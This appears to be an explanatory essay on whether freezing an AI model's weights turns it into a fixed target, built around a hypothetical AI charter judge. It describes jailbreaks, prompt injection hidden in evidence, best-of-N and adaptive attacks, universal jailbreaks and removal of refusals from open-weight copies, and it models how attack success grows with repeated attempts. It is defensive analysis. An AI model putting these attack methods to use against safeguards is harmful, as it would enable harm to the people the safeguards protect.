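# Frozen AI Models as Fixed Targets for Attackers

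## Why someone would freeze an AI model, and the argument against it

A frozen AI model is one that its owners keep using but no longer change. Freezing appeals to anyone who wants an AI to apply the same rules for decades, because a model that never changes cannot drift from its original purpose. But the model also keeps every weakness it had when it was frozen, and attackers can search for those weaknesses for as long as it stays in service. Whether freezing is wise depends largely on whether the danger from attacks on a frozen model grows faster than the danger from small, unintended changes that accumulate when owners keep repairing a model.

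Today's AI models are neural networks, which are large webs of simple, connected calculating units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights determine how the model responds to any input. A program sets the weights during training by running the model on a great many examples and adjusting the weights a little each time, until the outputs are roughly what the developers want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a long pre-training stage, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and a shorter post-training stage, in which developers reward wanted outputs and penalise unwanted ones. A model's habit of refusing dangerous requests comes mostly from post-training.

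Developers normally keep monitoring and adjusting a model after its release. When they find a weakness, they can patch it by changing the model's weights, but a frozen model gets no patches.

An adversarial input is one designed to make a model behave in a way its makers did not intend. A jailbreak is an adversarial input, or a method of producing one, that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. The attacker in a jailbreak is usually the person typing. In prompt injection, the attacker hides hostile instructions in a web page, an email or a document, which the model then reads while working for someone else. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) attributes prompt injection to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. When a user asks a model to summarise a letter, the request and the letter both arrive as text, and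 nothing reliably separates the instructions from the data.

### Storing a goal for a very long time

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2023), makes the fullest case that an AI could hold an institution to its founding goals. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Lock-in means that an institution's goals stay fixed for a very long time and nobody inside or outside it can change them.

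A written rule preserves little of what its writers thought. The people who wrote the Bible still influence the world, but nobody can find out what they would have thought about a dilemma that a new technology creates, because they did not record enough of their views. An AI could spend a long time going over edge cases with an institution's founders before they retired, and keep a large record of what they believed. Whenever a hard case came up later, the institution could start the stored AI afresh and ask it for a judgment. Finnveden and his co-authors think this would work for quite nuanced goals, such as keeping a civilisation's decisions democratic or enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction. They conclude that AGI-based institutions could pursue such goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This is a claim about feasibility, and they say little about whether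 anyone would do it. They are also less sure about giving an AI the right goal, and keeping it loyal while it learns, than about storing the goal.

*AGI and Lock-in* bases its confidence about storage on digital error correction, and a reply in the paper's online discussion calculates how much extra storage this would take. If each bit has a probability *p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of flipping by accident on any given day, an unprotected bit survives a billion years (about 3.65 × 10¹¹ days) with probability *e*^(−5.5), or 0.4 per cent. If the system instead keeps three copies of each bit and resets them to the majority value once a day, an error persists only when two of the three flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 3*p*². Nearly every bit then survives, though a petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) would still collect a million errors or more. With five copies, three must flip on the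 same day, which has a probability of about 10*p*³, and the whole petabyte survives a billion years intact with a probability of about 99.99 per cent. Keeping five such stores in distant places, to guard against earthquakes and careless deletion, brings the total to 25 times the original storage.

Storing a frozen model is cheap because even one with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills only about two terabytes, a five-hundredth of a petabyte. The estimate assumes that somebody keeps the electricity on and replaces worn-out hardware, and that errors occur independently.

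In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a government could use a frozen model to fix a constitution for good. It would train an AGI with the goal of enforcing the constitution, give it the power to do so, and store copies of its weights in several places. The AIs doing the daily work would keep learning, so their weights would change. From time to time the government would reload the original, which would be useful only because nobody had altered it, to check that the working AIs still adhered to the constitution. MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton about the US Constitution instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court.

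Freezing a model's weights also prevents the public from changing the model, which they can do if it keeps learning from them. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and updated it in real time from its conversations. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter, which also learned from new data. NIST, which collects these cases, observes that the attackers were counting on continuous updates.

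An invented city is a simpler example than a world government. Its founders adopt a charter, train an AI to judge disputes under it, test the AI until they are satisfied, and freeze it for fifty years. The charter forbids some rulings, such as taking a resident's home without compensation. Litigants submit pleadings and exhibits, and the model returns a ruling with reasons. Some litigants want the forbidden rulings and have money to spend on getting them. They could try a jailbreak, which is a pleading worded to make the model grant a forbidden ruling, or a prompt injection, such as hostile instructions hidden in a surveyor's report that the model reads as evidence.

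### Why exact copies keep the weakness

The charter judge has weights *w* and gives the ruling *f*(*w*, *x*) on a pleading *x*. Error correction guarantees that the court's computers still hold exactly *w* and still compute exactly *f*(*w*, *x*). It doesn't protect against an adversarial pleading *x*\*, for which *f*(*w*, *x*\*) is a ruling that the charter forbids, because that ruling is the program's correct output. Error correction makes the attack more dependable, since as long as *w* stays the same, *x*\* will produce the same ruling in year fifty as in year one (or the same odds of it, if the model picks its words partly by chance).

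Finnveden and colleagues write that error correction guarantees only "correct storage of data and correct execution of programs"; it doesn't prevent changes caused by the correct processing of data. Their concern is an AI whose values shift as it learns about the world. Freezing the model addresses that concern because its weights no longer change. But an adversarial input can still succeed, because the system processes it correctly and the attack doesn't depend on changing the model's values.

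Redundancy doesn't help either. The storage estimate works because accidents to different copies are independent, and Finnveden and his co-authors accept that this fails for large events, since a meteor that hits a computer damages every bit in it at once. Their remedy is to keep the copies far apart, because one meteor cannot hit every continent. But distance doesn't protect against a pleading. If identical judges in five cities receive the same *x*\*, all five have the same flaw, so a majority vote among them is a weak safeguard.

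A commenter on *AGI and Lock-in* described a version of this problem with no attacker. A civilisation has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds what looks like a convincing argument for a new design that yields twice as much pleasure from the same resources. But the argument relies on a flaw in reasoning that is widespread among the civilisation's AIs, and the new design produces something else. The stated goal hasn't changed, but the civilisation no longer pursues it. Someone replied, broadly accepting the point and suggesting that the reasoning be repeated under many different conditions and reviewed by many different people and AIs. That helps to the extent that the reviewers differ from one another, which copies of one frozen model do not.

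Preserving a model, which means keeping *w* unchanged, is therefore separate from making it robust. Bengio and colleagues define robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including when malicious users try to make the system act harmfully. The charter judge could be perfectly preserved for its entire term and still have poor robustness throughout.

*AGI and Lock-in* names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about how much control a lasting institution would need over the people around it. An institution with copies of everything important across the world could survive almost any physical attack, but Finnveden and colleagues concede that some hacks might cause worldwide trouble where power is highly centralised and do no such harm in a more decentralised world. They also expect the institution to make mistakes, but are reassured that each time it noticed one, "the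 system could adapt" to make similar mistakes less likely. A strictly frozen model cannot do that. The institution can still adapt outside the weights, by filtering what reaches the model or by overruling it, but somebody has to be in charge of those changes. Their own design is looser than a strict freeze, since they expect that when testing turns up inputs on which an AI behaves badly, the institution could usually find the cause and modify the AI.

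### The argument in five premises

The case against freezing a model for a long time can be laid out like this:

1. On the day of the freeze, the model has weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.
2. Attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is in service.
3. What they find stays valid, and they can share it.
4. The stock of weaknesses does not run out.
5. Nothing outside the weights makes up for the weaknesses inside them.

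Therefore the risk that someone exploits the model rises with time.

"Rises with time" can mean two things. The first is that the chance of at least one attack having succeeded by a given year never falls. This is true of every system, patched or not, so it is no reason to prefer patching. The second, which is worth testing, is that a successful attack is more likely in year forty than in year one. The premises support this because attackers keep finding attacks that work, and a frozen model never gets the patches that would stop some of them from working.

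Present-day evidence for the existence of weaknesses (premise 1) is strong. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which deals with misuse detectors for Google's Gemini models, calls adversarial examples "a foundational and unsolved problem in machine learning" and cites research on them from 2013. Recent models resist well without resisting completely. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the cheapest form of attack was a single persuasive message, with no feedback and no search for a better wording. It succeeded in 0.42 per cent of attempts against Claude Fable 5, 3.00 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63 per cent against Claude Fable 5.1. (The higher version number did not bring a lower rate, which is a small warning to anyone who assumes that a newer model is always a safer one.)

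The city's founders could test their judge far more thoroughly than this before they freeze it, which would help but could not show that no vulnerabilities remain. NIST points out that an evaluation measures a model's vulnerabilities at one moment and may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could exploit. The founders have perhaps a year to test the judge, while their opponents have fifty years to look for weaknesses. Finnveden and colleagues add that testers cannot feasibly produce some inputs, such as very long ones.

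A better reply is that the technology is improving, so a model frozen in 2040 might be much harder to attack than any model of 2026. The evidence partly supports this. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second key update, records that training methods for resisting attack improved during 2025 and that the success rate of prompt injection fell, but that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The improvement also came from training new weights, which a freeze rules out, so a model frozen in 2040 would still have only its 2040 defences in 2090.

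Attackers' ability to keep trying matters because they can learn from each failure. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that someone who studies each reply before rewording the attack finds out which parts of a defence are solid and which are weak. Defences that looked strong against a fixed list of attacks have failed once attackers could adapt to them. The red-team study found a similar pattern, with attacks that adapt or persuade accounting for 94 per cent of the confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 97 per cent of those of Fable 5, while ready-made disguises for a request achieved almost nothing against either model. A court is badly placed to withhold this kind of feedback because it owes litigants a ruling with reasons, and a losing attacker can learn from the reasons which part of the pleading failed. It cannot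 easily turn people away either, although the all-powerful institution of *AGI and Lock-in* could at least keep its attackers under surveillance.

Attackers also get better tools while the judge stays the same. The Gemini work describes a shift from writing jailbreaks by hand to searching for them automatically, with language models now doing some of the attacking. By the later decades of the charter, litigants would have AI systems far more capable than the judge and could use them solely to attack it.

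One half of premise 3, that a successful attack stays valid, needs almost no evidence. It follows from the definition of freezing, provided the attacker can give the same input to the same weights again. How easily attacks spread from one person to another is an empirical question.

The claim that weaknesses do not run out matters because it determines whether the court can protect the frozen judge by blocking known attacks. Suppose the judge had only forty exploitable flaws. Attackers who found them could use them for the rest of the fifty years unless the court blocked them, but the court could list all forty attacks and stop each one before it reached the judge. If the flaws are endless, or too many to list, the court can never finish blocking them one by one and must rely on defences that also stop attacks nobody has seen yet.

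The last premise concerns outer safeguards, which are filters, monitors or access rules that surround a model and that its keepers can change without altering the weights. The charter court could screen pleadings, send suspicious ones to a human, or restart the judge from its original state before every case. If such measures work well enough, a weakness in the weights need not lead to a forbidden ruling. The last premise is then false, and the argument fails even if the other four are true. But a safeguard good enough to do this for fifty years would itself need updating, and whoever updates it gains some power over which cases the judge sees and which of its rulings stand.

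### The danger in repairing the model

The alternative to freezing the judge is to patch it whenever someone finds a weakness, but each patch may alter its goal. Nobody knows how to identify the weights that hold the judge's understanding of the charter and leave them unchanged during a repair. Finnveden and colleagues note that humans seem to store their values as a distributed mixture of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. If AI systems do the same, a patch that teaches the judge to resist one kind of pleading also changes weights that shape how it reads the charter.

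Drift is unintended change of this sort over a series of modifications, and it can accumulate just as attacks do. Suppose the court patches its judge once a month for fifty years, or 600 times, and each patch has a one in a thousand chance of shifting the judge's reading of some important clause. If the patches are independent, the chance of at least one such shift is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent. The one in a thousand figure is invented, but the founders would need to believe the real one was far lower before they could call regular patching safe, and by year forty none of them may be around to check. Patching also requires somebody to have the authority to change the weights, and a faction that captured this authority could alter the judge directly instead of jailbreaking it.

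The choice is therefore between goal fidelity, meaning how closely the judge still pursues the goals it started with, and adaptability, meaning its ability to change in response to new attacks, facts or circumstances. A strict freeze preserves as much fidelity as copying can and gives up all adaptability in the weights. If an attacker defeats a frozen judge, the damage is limited to the cases in which someone uses the attack, and every other litigant still gets the charter as the founders meant it. If a patched judge drifts, the change can affect everyone who comes before the court, perhaps so slightly in each case that nobody appeals. However, the court can detect drift if it keeps the original weights and compares how the old and new judges rule on the same cases. A successful attack on the original produces no such discrepancy, because the original is behaving exactly as it always would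 have.

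## What exactly is frozen, and who can reach it

The city could use its frozen judge in at least three ways. It could publish the weights for anyone to download, so that residents can check how the judge would rule. It could rent a snapshot, a dated version of a model that a company runs unchanged on its own computers. Or it could hold the only copies in the courthouse and let only its officials query them. The weights are frozen in all three cases, but an attacker's chances differ a great deal.

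Attackers have a large advantage if they can search offline by running the model on their own hardware. They can try as many inputs as their computers will process, and nobody sees the failures. They can also inspect the model's internal calculations and learn more about a near miss than they could from the answer alone. An attacker who must use someone else's interface usually sees only the answers and leaves a record of every attempt.

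| | Published weights | Provider's snapshot | Sealed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can attackers search offline? | Yes, without limit | Only if the weights leak | Only if the weights leak |
| Can defenders count or see attempts? | Not on private copies | Yes, if the provider reads its logs | Yes, if someone checks the officials' logs |
| Can defenders cut off an attacker? | No | Yes, though the attacker may open a new account | Yes, though a court may owe litigants a hearing |
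| Can filters around the model still change? | Only on copies the defender runs | Yes | Yes |
| Can defenders withdraw the model? | No | Yes | Yes |

### Published weights

An open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, is the clearest real example of a permanently frozen target. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, in late 2026. Its download page lists 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fit on a single large hard drive. Moonshot cannot change the weights in copies that people have already downloaded.

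The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that defenders can't patch jailbreaks and other weaknesses in open-weight models because they no longer host the weights. AISI also measured how long its experts needed to find a strong universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests to the same model. The experts needed much less time for open-weight models than for well-defended closed models, whose weights stay with the developer. They needed about the same time for open-weight models as for closed models with weaker defences, so keeping the weights private was not enough by itself to make a model hard to break.

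AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and money that developers put into them. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. The developer of a closed model can keep improving its safeguards after release. AISI's experts took over seven hours to break one closed system, compared with ten minutes for another released six months earlier. The developer of an open-weight model has to finish all work on the released weights by the day of publication.

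In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explained that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses control over who can reach the model, which monitoring, filtering and banning users all require. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily. When AISI tested the hacking skills of DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, the model occasionally refused a task, but it complied after the testers asked again a few times.

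Once a model is published, its maker can't change the released copies, but anyone who has a copy can change their own. Someone who wants help with a forbidden task can retrain a private copy until it stops refusing, without needing an adversarial input. This doesn't work against the charter judge, because a litigant can retrain a private copy to say anything but only the court's copy can issue a ruling. The litigant can still use a private copy for rehearsal, and it is most useful if left unaltered. Evidence about how cheaply people remove refusals from open-weight models therefore has little bearing on the court, while evidence about adversarial inputs is more relevant.

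FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, published a test of that sort on 9 November 2026, five days after the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3 per cent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they used one fixed short text, the model gave harmful help on up to 99.4 per cent of requests. That figure is a maximum, not an average, but the text was the same every time, so an attacker who has it does not need to search further.

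Moonshot AI also runs the model itself. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company offered the model through its own apps and its API (an interface through which other programs send requests) and promised the full weights by 4 November. Attackers can therefore target the same weights through Moonshot's service or on a downloaded copy. An attack that gets through the service should also work on a downloaded copy, which has no more protection than the service and may have none. An attack that works on a downloaded copy may not work on the service, because the service could have a filter that the download lacks. Moonshot can add such a filter now or publish a repaired version, but neither would change the copies that people already have, and an attacker has no reason to replace a vulnerable copy with a repaired one.

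Some safeguards survive publication because they limit what the model learns in the first place. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights. The company says this reduced the model's hacking skills. AISI had seen early evidence that such removal can work while preserving harmless abilities, though it was unclear how precisely developers could target it.

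Removing knowledge in this way would do little to protect the charter judge. A chemistry assistant can do its job without information on how to make a nerve agent, but a judge that can order the sale of a home with compensation needs no further knowledge to order one without compensation.

### A snapshot behind a provider's interface

A company that hosts a snapshot can log every request, close accounts, add filters and switch the model off. These powers help against attackers, but they also mean that the model stays frozen only as long as the company chooses. AISI says one benefit of open-weight models is that they offer "a dependable base that providers can't change or deprecate". Founders who rent a snapshot give that up, and would need the company, or a successor, to honour the arrangement for fifty years.

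They would also need to know that the snapshot's weights are actually fixed. AISI cautions that developers can update models after release, and some of its own results come from later versions of a model than the one first sold, so the same product name doesn't prove that the weights are the same. The court could send the same test cases every month and compare the answers, which would expose large changes but could miss small ones.

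A developer may have the power to stop attackers and not use it. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek V4-Pro entirely through DeepSeek's official API, where the company could in principle have watched and filtered everything. The model blocked every direct request for help with serious harm, but three attack methods succeeded between 98 and 100 per cent of the time and took an attacker between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work.

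Some other providers do much better. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. Finding universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in every field tested would cost an estimated $58. Gemini 3.1 Pro also broke for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with these attacks would cost more than $14,000. These estimates assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and little expertise, so a skilled attacker might pay less. FAR.AI credits the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. A court that rents a snapshot relies on its provider to keep investing in defences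 for a model that may no longer earn much money.

### A model sealed inside an institution

If only officials can query the AI judge, attackers can't search offline for an attack that works, and the court can keep a record of every query. But an official who gives the judge a litigant's pleading also delivers any attack hidden in it. A court can't restrict the model to text written by its own staff, as a weapons laboratory perhaps could, because it has to read what outsiders submit.

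Sealing the judge still slows attackers down. A litigant who files one pleading a month gets 600 attempts in fifty years. A hundred litigants working together get 60,000, which is still fewer than the several hundred thousand prompts FAR.AI's toolkit sent to compare four models. Each pleading also identifies the person filing it, may require a fee, and may take weeks to get an answer. Officials face none of these obstacles. A corrupt clerk could test attacks on the judge at night, so someone other than the clerks has to read the logs.

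The seal also has to hold for all fifty years. One stolen copy gives attackers everything that publication would have given them, and the court can't take it back and may not even learn of the theft. Residents may also dislike having a judge they can't inspect. The court could address part of their concern by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights. Independent auditors could check the copy in use against the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the judge. The hash wouldn't reveal the weights, but residents still couldn't test how the judge rules.

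### Hard cases

Suppose the court never changes the judge's weights but updates a filter in front of the judge every month. A pleading *x*\* for which *f*(*w*, *x*\*) is still a forbidden ruling might get through the filter in year five but be blocked in year six. The premise that successful attacks stay valid therefore holds only for the frozen model, not for the court as a whole. Changes to the filter can also affect the court's fidelity to the charter. If the people who maintain the filter rejected every pleading from a tenant, the court would come to favour landlords without anyone changing a single weight.

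A model with frozen weights *w* can still keep notes or consult its earlier rulings. Its answer then depends on that record *r* as well as on the pleading *x*, and we can write it as *f*(*w*, *x*, *r*). As the record grows, the rulings can shift even though *w* stays the same, and an attacker could plant something in one case to influence a later one. Restarting the judge from its original state before every case, with no record, prevents this. But the judge then cannot recognise an attack even after seeing a thousand variations of it, and the attacker always faces exactly the same target, which makes it easier to reuse an attack that works within a single case.

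The meaning of words can change too. Suppose that by year thirty, most of the city's residents subscribe to rooms in shared buildings, and people use "home" only for a house that somebody owns. A developer asks to clear one of these buildings and says it contains no homes, which is true in current usage. The judge learned the word thirty years earlier, so it takes this to mean that nobody lives there and allows the clearance without compensation. The residents lose the protection the founders intended for them, even though nobody has lied or changed the weights.

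This weakness had no practical effect on the day of the freeze, because nobody wrote pleadings that way then. A frozen judge can therefore become easier to exploit without changing, and a less honest developer could choose the new wording on purpose. Even someone who values the judge's older understanding of the charter, because they want it to keep its original meaning, needs the judge to understand modern pleadings. The court could supply a glossary with each case, though whoever wrote it would have some influence over the rulings.

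### Where the argument fits

The argument against freezing applies best to published weights, particularly when the attacker runs the copy. Such an attacker can search for attacks without limit and reuse whatever works, with no outer safeguard to block them. The argument applies less well to a provider's snapshot, because the provider can respond to attacks without changing the weights and can retire the model long before decades of searching have succeeded.

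A sealed model is the least like a fixed target, since its keepers can both limit the attempts and change the defences. The charter judge is a sealed model as long as its weights stay secret. If they leak, or if the city publishes them for the sake of openness, litigants can test pleadings privately on their own copy and file only one that works. The court would then see one ordinary-looking document instead of thousands of failures, and would have to stop it at the first attempt. It would still be in a better position than Moonshot is with its downloaded copies, because every pleading has to pass through the court's own filters and officials before it can become a ruling.

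## How success against an unchanged model grows with attempts and with skill

An attacker can raise the chance of success against a frozen model by making more attempts or better ones. The effect of more attempts is easier to analyse, but it supports the argument against freezing less than one might expect.

### Many attempts at one ruling

Suppose a litigant wants one particular forbidden ruling from the charter judge and files a series of different pleadings to get it. Each pleading has the same small probability *p* of working, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one of them works is therefore

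1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each independent attempt has a probability *p* of 0.001 of working, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent after 1,000 attempts and 99 per cent after 5,000. For small *p*, the chance after *N* attempts is very close to 1 − *e*^(−*pN*), so an attacker whose attempts are ten times less likely to work needs about ten times as many for the same chance of success.

If each pleading has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success (*p* = 0.001), a litigant who files one a month for fifty years, or 600 in all, has a 45 per cent chance of getting the ruling. (The same formula gave the same figure for the risk of drift from 600 monthly patches.) A hundred such litigants would file 60,000 pleadings, and together they would have a 45 per cent chance even if only one pleading in 100,000 worked.

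Freezing the judge stops the court from lowering *p*. If the court instead patched the judge and halved *p* every year, the expected number of successes would be 12 × 0.001 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or 0.024, so the chance of even one success would stay below 2.4 per cent however long the litigant kept filing. Real patches won't halve *p* so regularly, and each one risks some drift. But the example shows that a litigant who keeps filing forever might never succeed against a target that improves fast enough, but will eventually succeed against a frozen one as long as *p* stays above zero.

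If *p* and the number of attempts per year stay constant, though, year forty is no more dangerous than year one. Twelve attempts a year at *p* = 0.001 give a 1.2 per cent chance of success in every year of the charter. The argument against freezing depends on that yearly chance rising, which requires more attempts per year or a higher *p*.

### Averages over many requests

Researchers usually take a list of forbidden requests, attack each one up to *N* times, and report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked. They rarely estimate *p* for a single request. Some requests are much harder to get through than others, which changes the shape of the curve.

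Imagine 100 different rulings that the charter forbids. Forty are easy to obtain, with *p* = 0.1 for each attempt. Forty are hard, with *p* = 0.001. The judge will never give the other twenty to these attackers, so for those *p* = 0. The expected results are:

| Attempts at each ruling | Easy rulings obtained (of 40) | Hard rulings obtained (of 40) | Impossible rulings obtained (of 20) | Total (of 100) |
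|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 100 | 40 | 4 | 0 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 25 | 0 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |

The average chance of success on a first attempt is about 4 per cent. Putting that average into the formula for a single ruling gives 98 rulings after 100 attempts, but the correct figure is 44. It's easy to make this mistake with real figures. In the red-team study of Anthropic's models, a single persuasive message worked in 0.42 per cent of attempts against Claude Fable 5. If every request had those odds, 1,000 messages would have a 98.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once on any given request. But most of the successes may have come from a few easy requests, with the rest close to impossible.

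The table also suggests that attackers whose skill never improved would make most of their discoveries early. The first 100 attempts at each ruling obtain 44 of the rulings, and the next 100 obtain only three or four more, because the remaining rulings are the hard ones. Over the decades, these attackers would find new kinds of forbidden ruling less and less often, but they could still obtain every kind they had already found from the frozen judge.

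Testing can't show whether a ruling is impossible to obtain or just very hard. If the founders make 10,000 attempts at a ruling and all of them fail, they can be 95 per cent confident only that *p* is below about 0.0003. At *p* = 0.0003, the lone litigant with 600 attempts has a 16 per cent chance of success, and the hundred litigants with 60,000 attempts are almost certain to succeed.

### A power law and a challenge to it

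*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known measurements of repeated attempts. Its method repeats a forbidden request with random changes to spelling and capitalisation until the model gives a harmful answer, with up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6 per cent of the requests when asked once in plain words, 41 per cent within 100 altered attempts, and 78 per cent within 10,000. Within 10,000 attempts, GPT-4o reached 89 per cent, and all eight models in the text experiments reached at least 50 per cent. A run of 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost $9 and reached 50 per cent. These 2024 models are long out of date, but the way success rose with the number of attempts is still of interest.

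For most of the models, the success rate followed a simple law:

−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law, meaning one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. With *a* = 5 and *b* = 0.35, the ASR is 0.7 per cent at *N* = 1, 37 per cent at 100 and 82 per cent at 10,000, which is close to the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies −log(ASR) by 10^(−0.35), or about 0.45, so the gains get smaller but never stop. Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final ASR with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. Their predictions were too low for the models with the highest final rates.

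When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20 per cent of the time. That is still much better than starting odds of one in a thousand, and ten more tries with the same prompt would have an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of producing at least one harmful answer. The prompt would keep those odds for as long as the model's weights stayed frozen.

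A power law is surprising here because the chance that all *N* attempts at a single request fail, (1 − *p*)^*N*, falls exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained the difference using the same jailbreak data. It confirmed that this chance falls exponentially for each request. The average across requests falls more slowly because a few requests are very hard to jailbreak. Roughly, the requests that still haven't succeeded after *N* attempts are those with *p* below 1/*N*. If the density of requests near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1), the share with *p* below 1/*N* is proportional to *N*^(−*b*). This gives the power law because, once most requests have succeeded, −log(ASR) nearly equals the share that haven't.

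One model, Llama 3 8B, broke faster than any power law would predict. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of very hard requests, since every request on the list succeeded within the permitted number of attempts. The exponent *b* therefore depends on both the model and the requests the testers chose. Founders who tested their judge on a different list of forbidden rulings could get a different curve from the same weights.

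Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent is fixed. Biroli borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which particles escape from traps by jumping over barriers of random height. A variation of a request gets a harmful answer with probability *e*^(−α − η/*T*), capped at 1. Here α is a barrier that belongs to the request, η is an extra barrier drawn at random for each variation, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the language model's choice of words is. Five numbers then describe how a language model responds to this kind of attack: the average and spread of α across requests, the average and spread of a quantity that governs how large η tends to be, and the correlation between α and that quantity.

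In this account the total barriers have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law would need, so the exponent rises with the number of attempts. In Biroli's measurements it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. A rising exponent is worse for defenders because the last requests succeed after fewer attempts than a fixed power law predicts. It is also consistent with the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues that came out too low.

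Biroli tested the idea on two small Qwen models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, using 400 harmful requests. Using the five numbers, fitted on up to 100 variations of each request, Biroli predicted the share of requests that would survive 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2. A rival method with a fixed exponent was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. But the fit required 30,000 responses per request, because the model answered each of the 100 variations 300 times. The run that Biroli was predicting used only 10,000 responses per request.

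The evidence is also narrow. Biroli fitted the five numbers to only five models, none with more than 9 billion weights, and made the long-range prediction only for the two Qwen models. Most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which requires access to the weights. However, random changes to the characters gave curves of the same general form. The theory also leaves out attacks that use the result of one attempt to choose the next, which a determined litigant would use.

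Biroli concludes that two models with the same average barrier can differ in strength if the barriers of one vary more widely. That model is weaker against a few attempts, because it has more low barriers, but stronger against very many, because it has some extremely high ones. Founders who need a judge to last for decades and expect 60,000 attempts should therefore care less about the average success rate in a short test than about which rulings have the high barriers. They would want a ruling that allows homes to be seized without compensation to have a high barrier.

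### How repeated sampling can mislead

An automated grader, typically another AI model, usually decides whether an answer counts as harmful, and its mistakes add up over repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly marks one in 100 harmless answers as harmful, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless answers to the same request is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. With 100 attempts per request, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to have failed on most of the requests tested.

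Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that repeating requests had a large effect. They sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old and small model, 100 times without changing the wording. One grader counted any answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, which gave an attack success rate of 100 per cent. A stricter grader, which also scored how specific and convincing each answer was, gave a rate of 50 per cent. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

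The 50 per cent figure is still worrying, because nobody had used a jailbreak. In the main experiment, where the model answered each request once, the stricter grader found no successes. A refusal on the first attempt was therefore weak evidence that the model would refuse on the next 99. But the stricter grader was a language model, and Nguyen and colleagues had not established its accuracy, so the 50 per cent figure is also rough.

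This problem affects the other studies to different degrees. Hughes and colleagues manually checked every output their grader flagged, though they counted partial answers as successes. In Biroli's study, a human audit found that only 14 per cent of the answers the main grader flagged on the smaller Qwen model were really harmful, compared with 79 per cent for a stricter grader. The theory predicted the curves about equally well under either grader, but the heights of the curves don't measure rates of real harm. Under the stricter standards, up to 43 of the 400 requests never produced an answer graded as harmful in 10,000 attempts.

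False alarms matter less to a litigant attacking the charter judge. The litigant needs an actual order to clear a home and couldn't use a garbled ruling that a careless grader might count as a success.

### When attackers improve and the target does not

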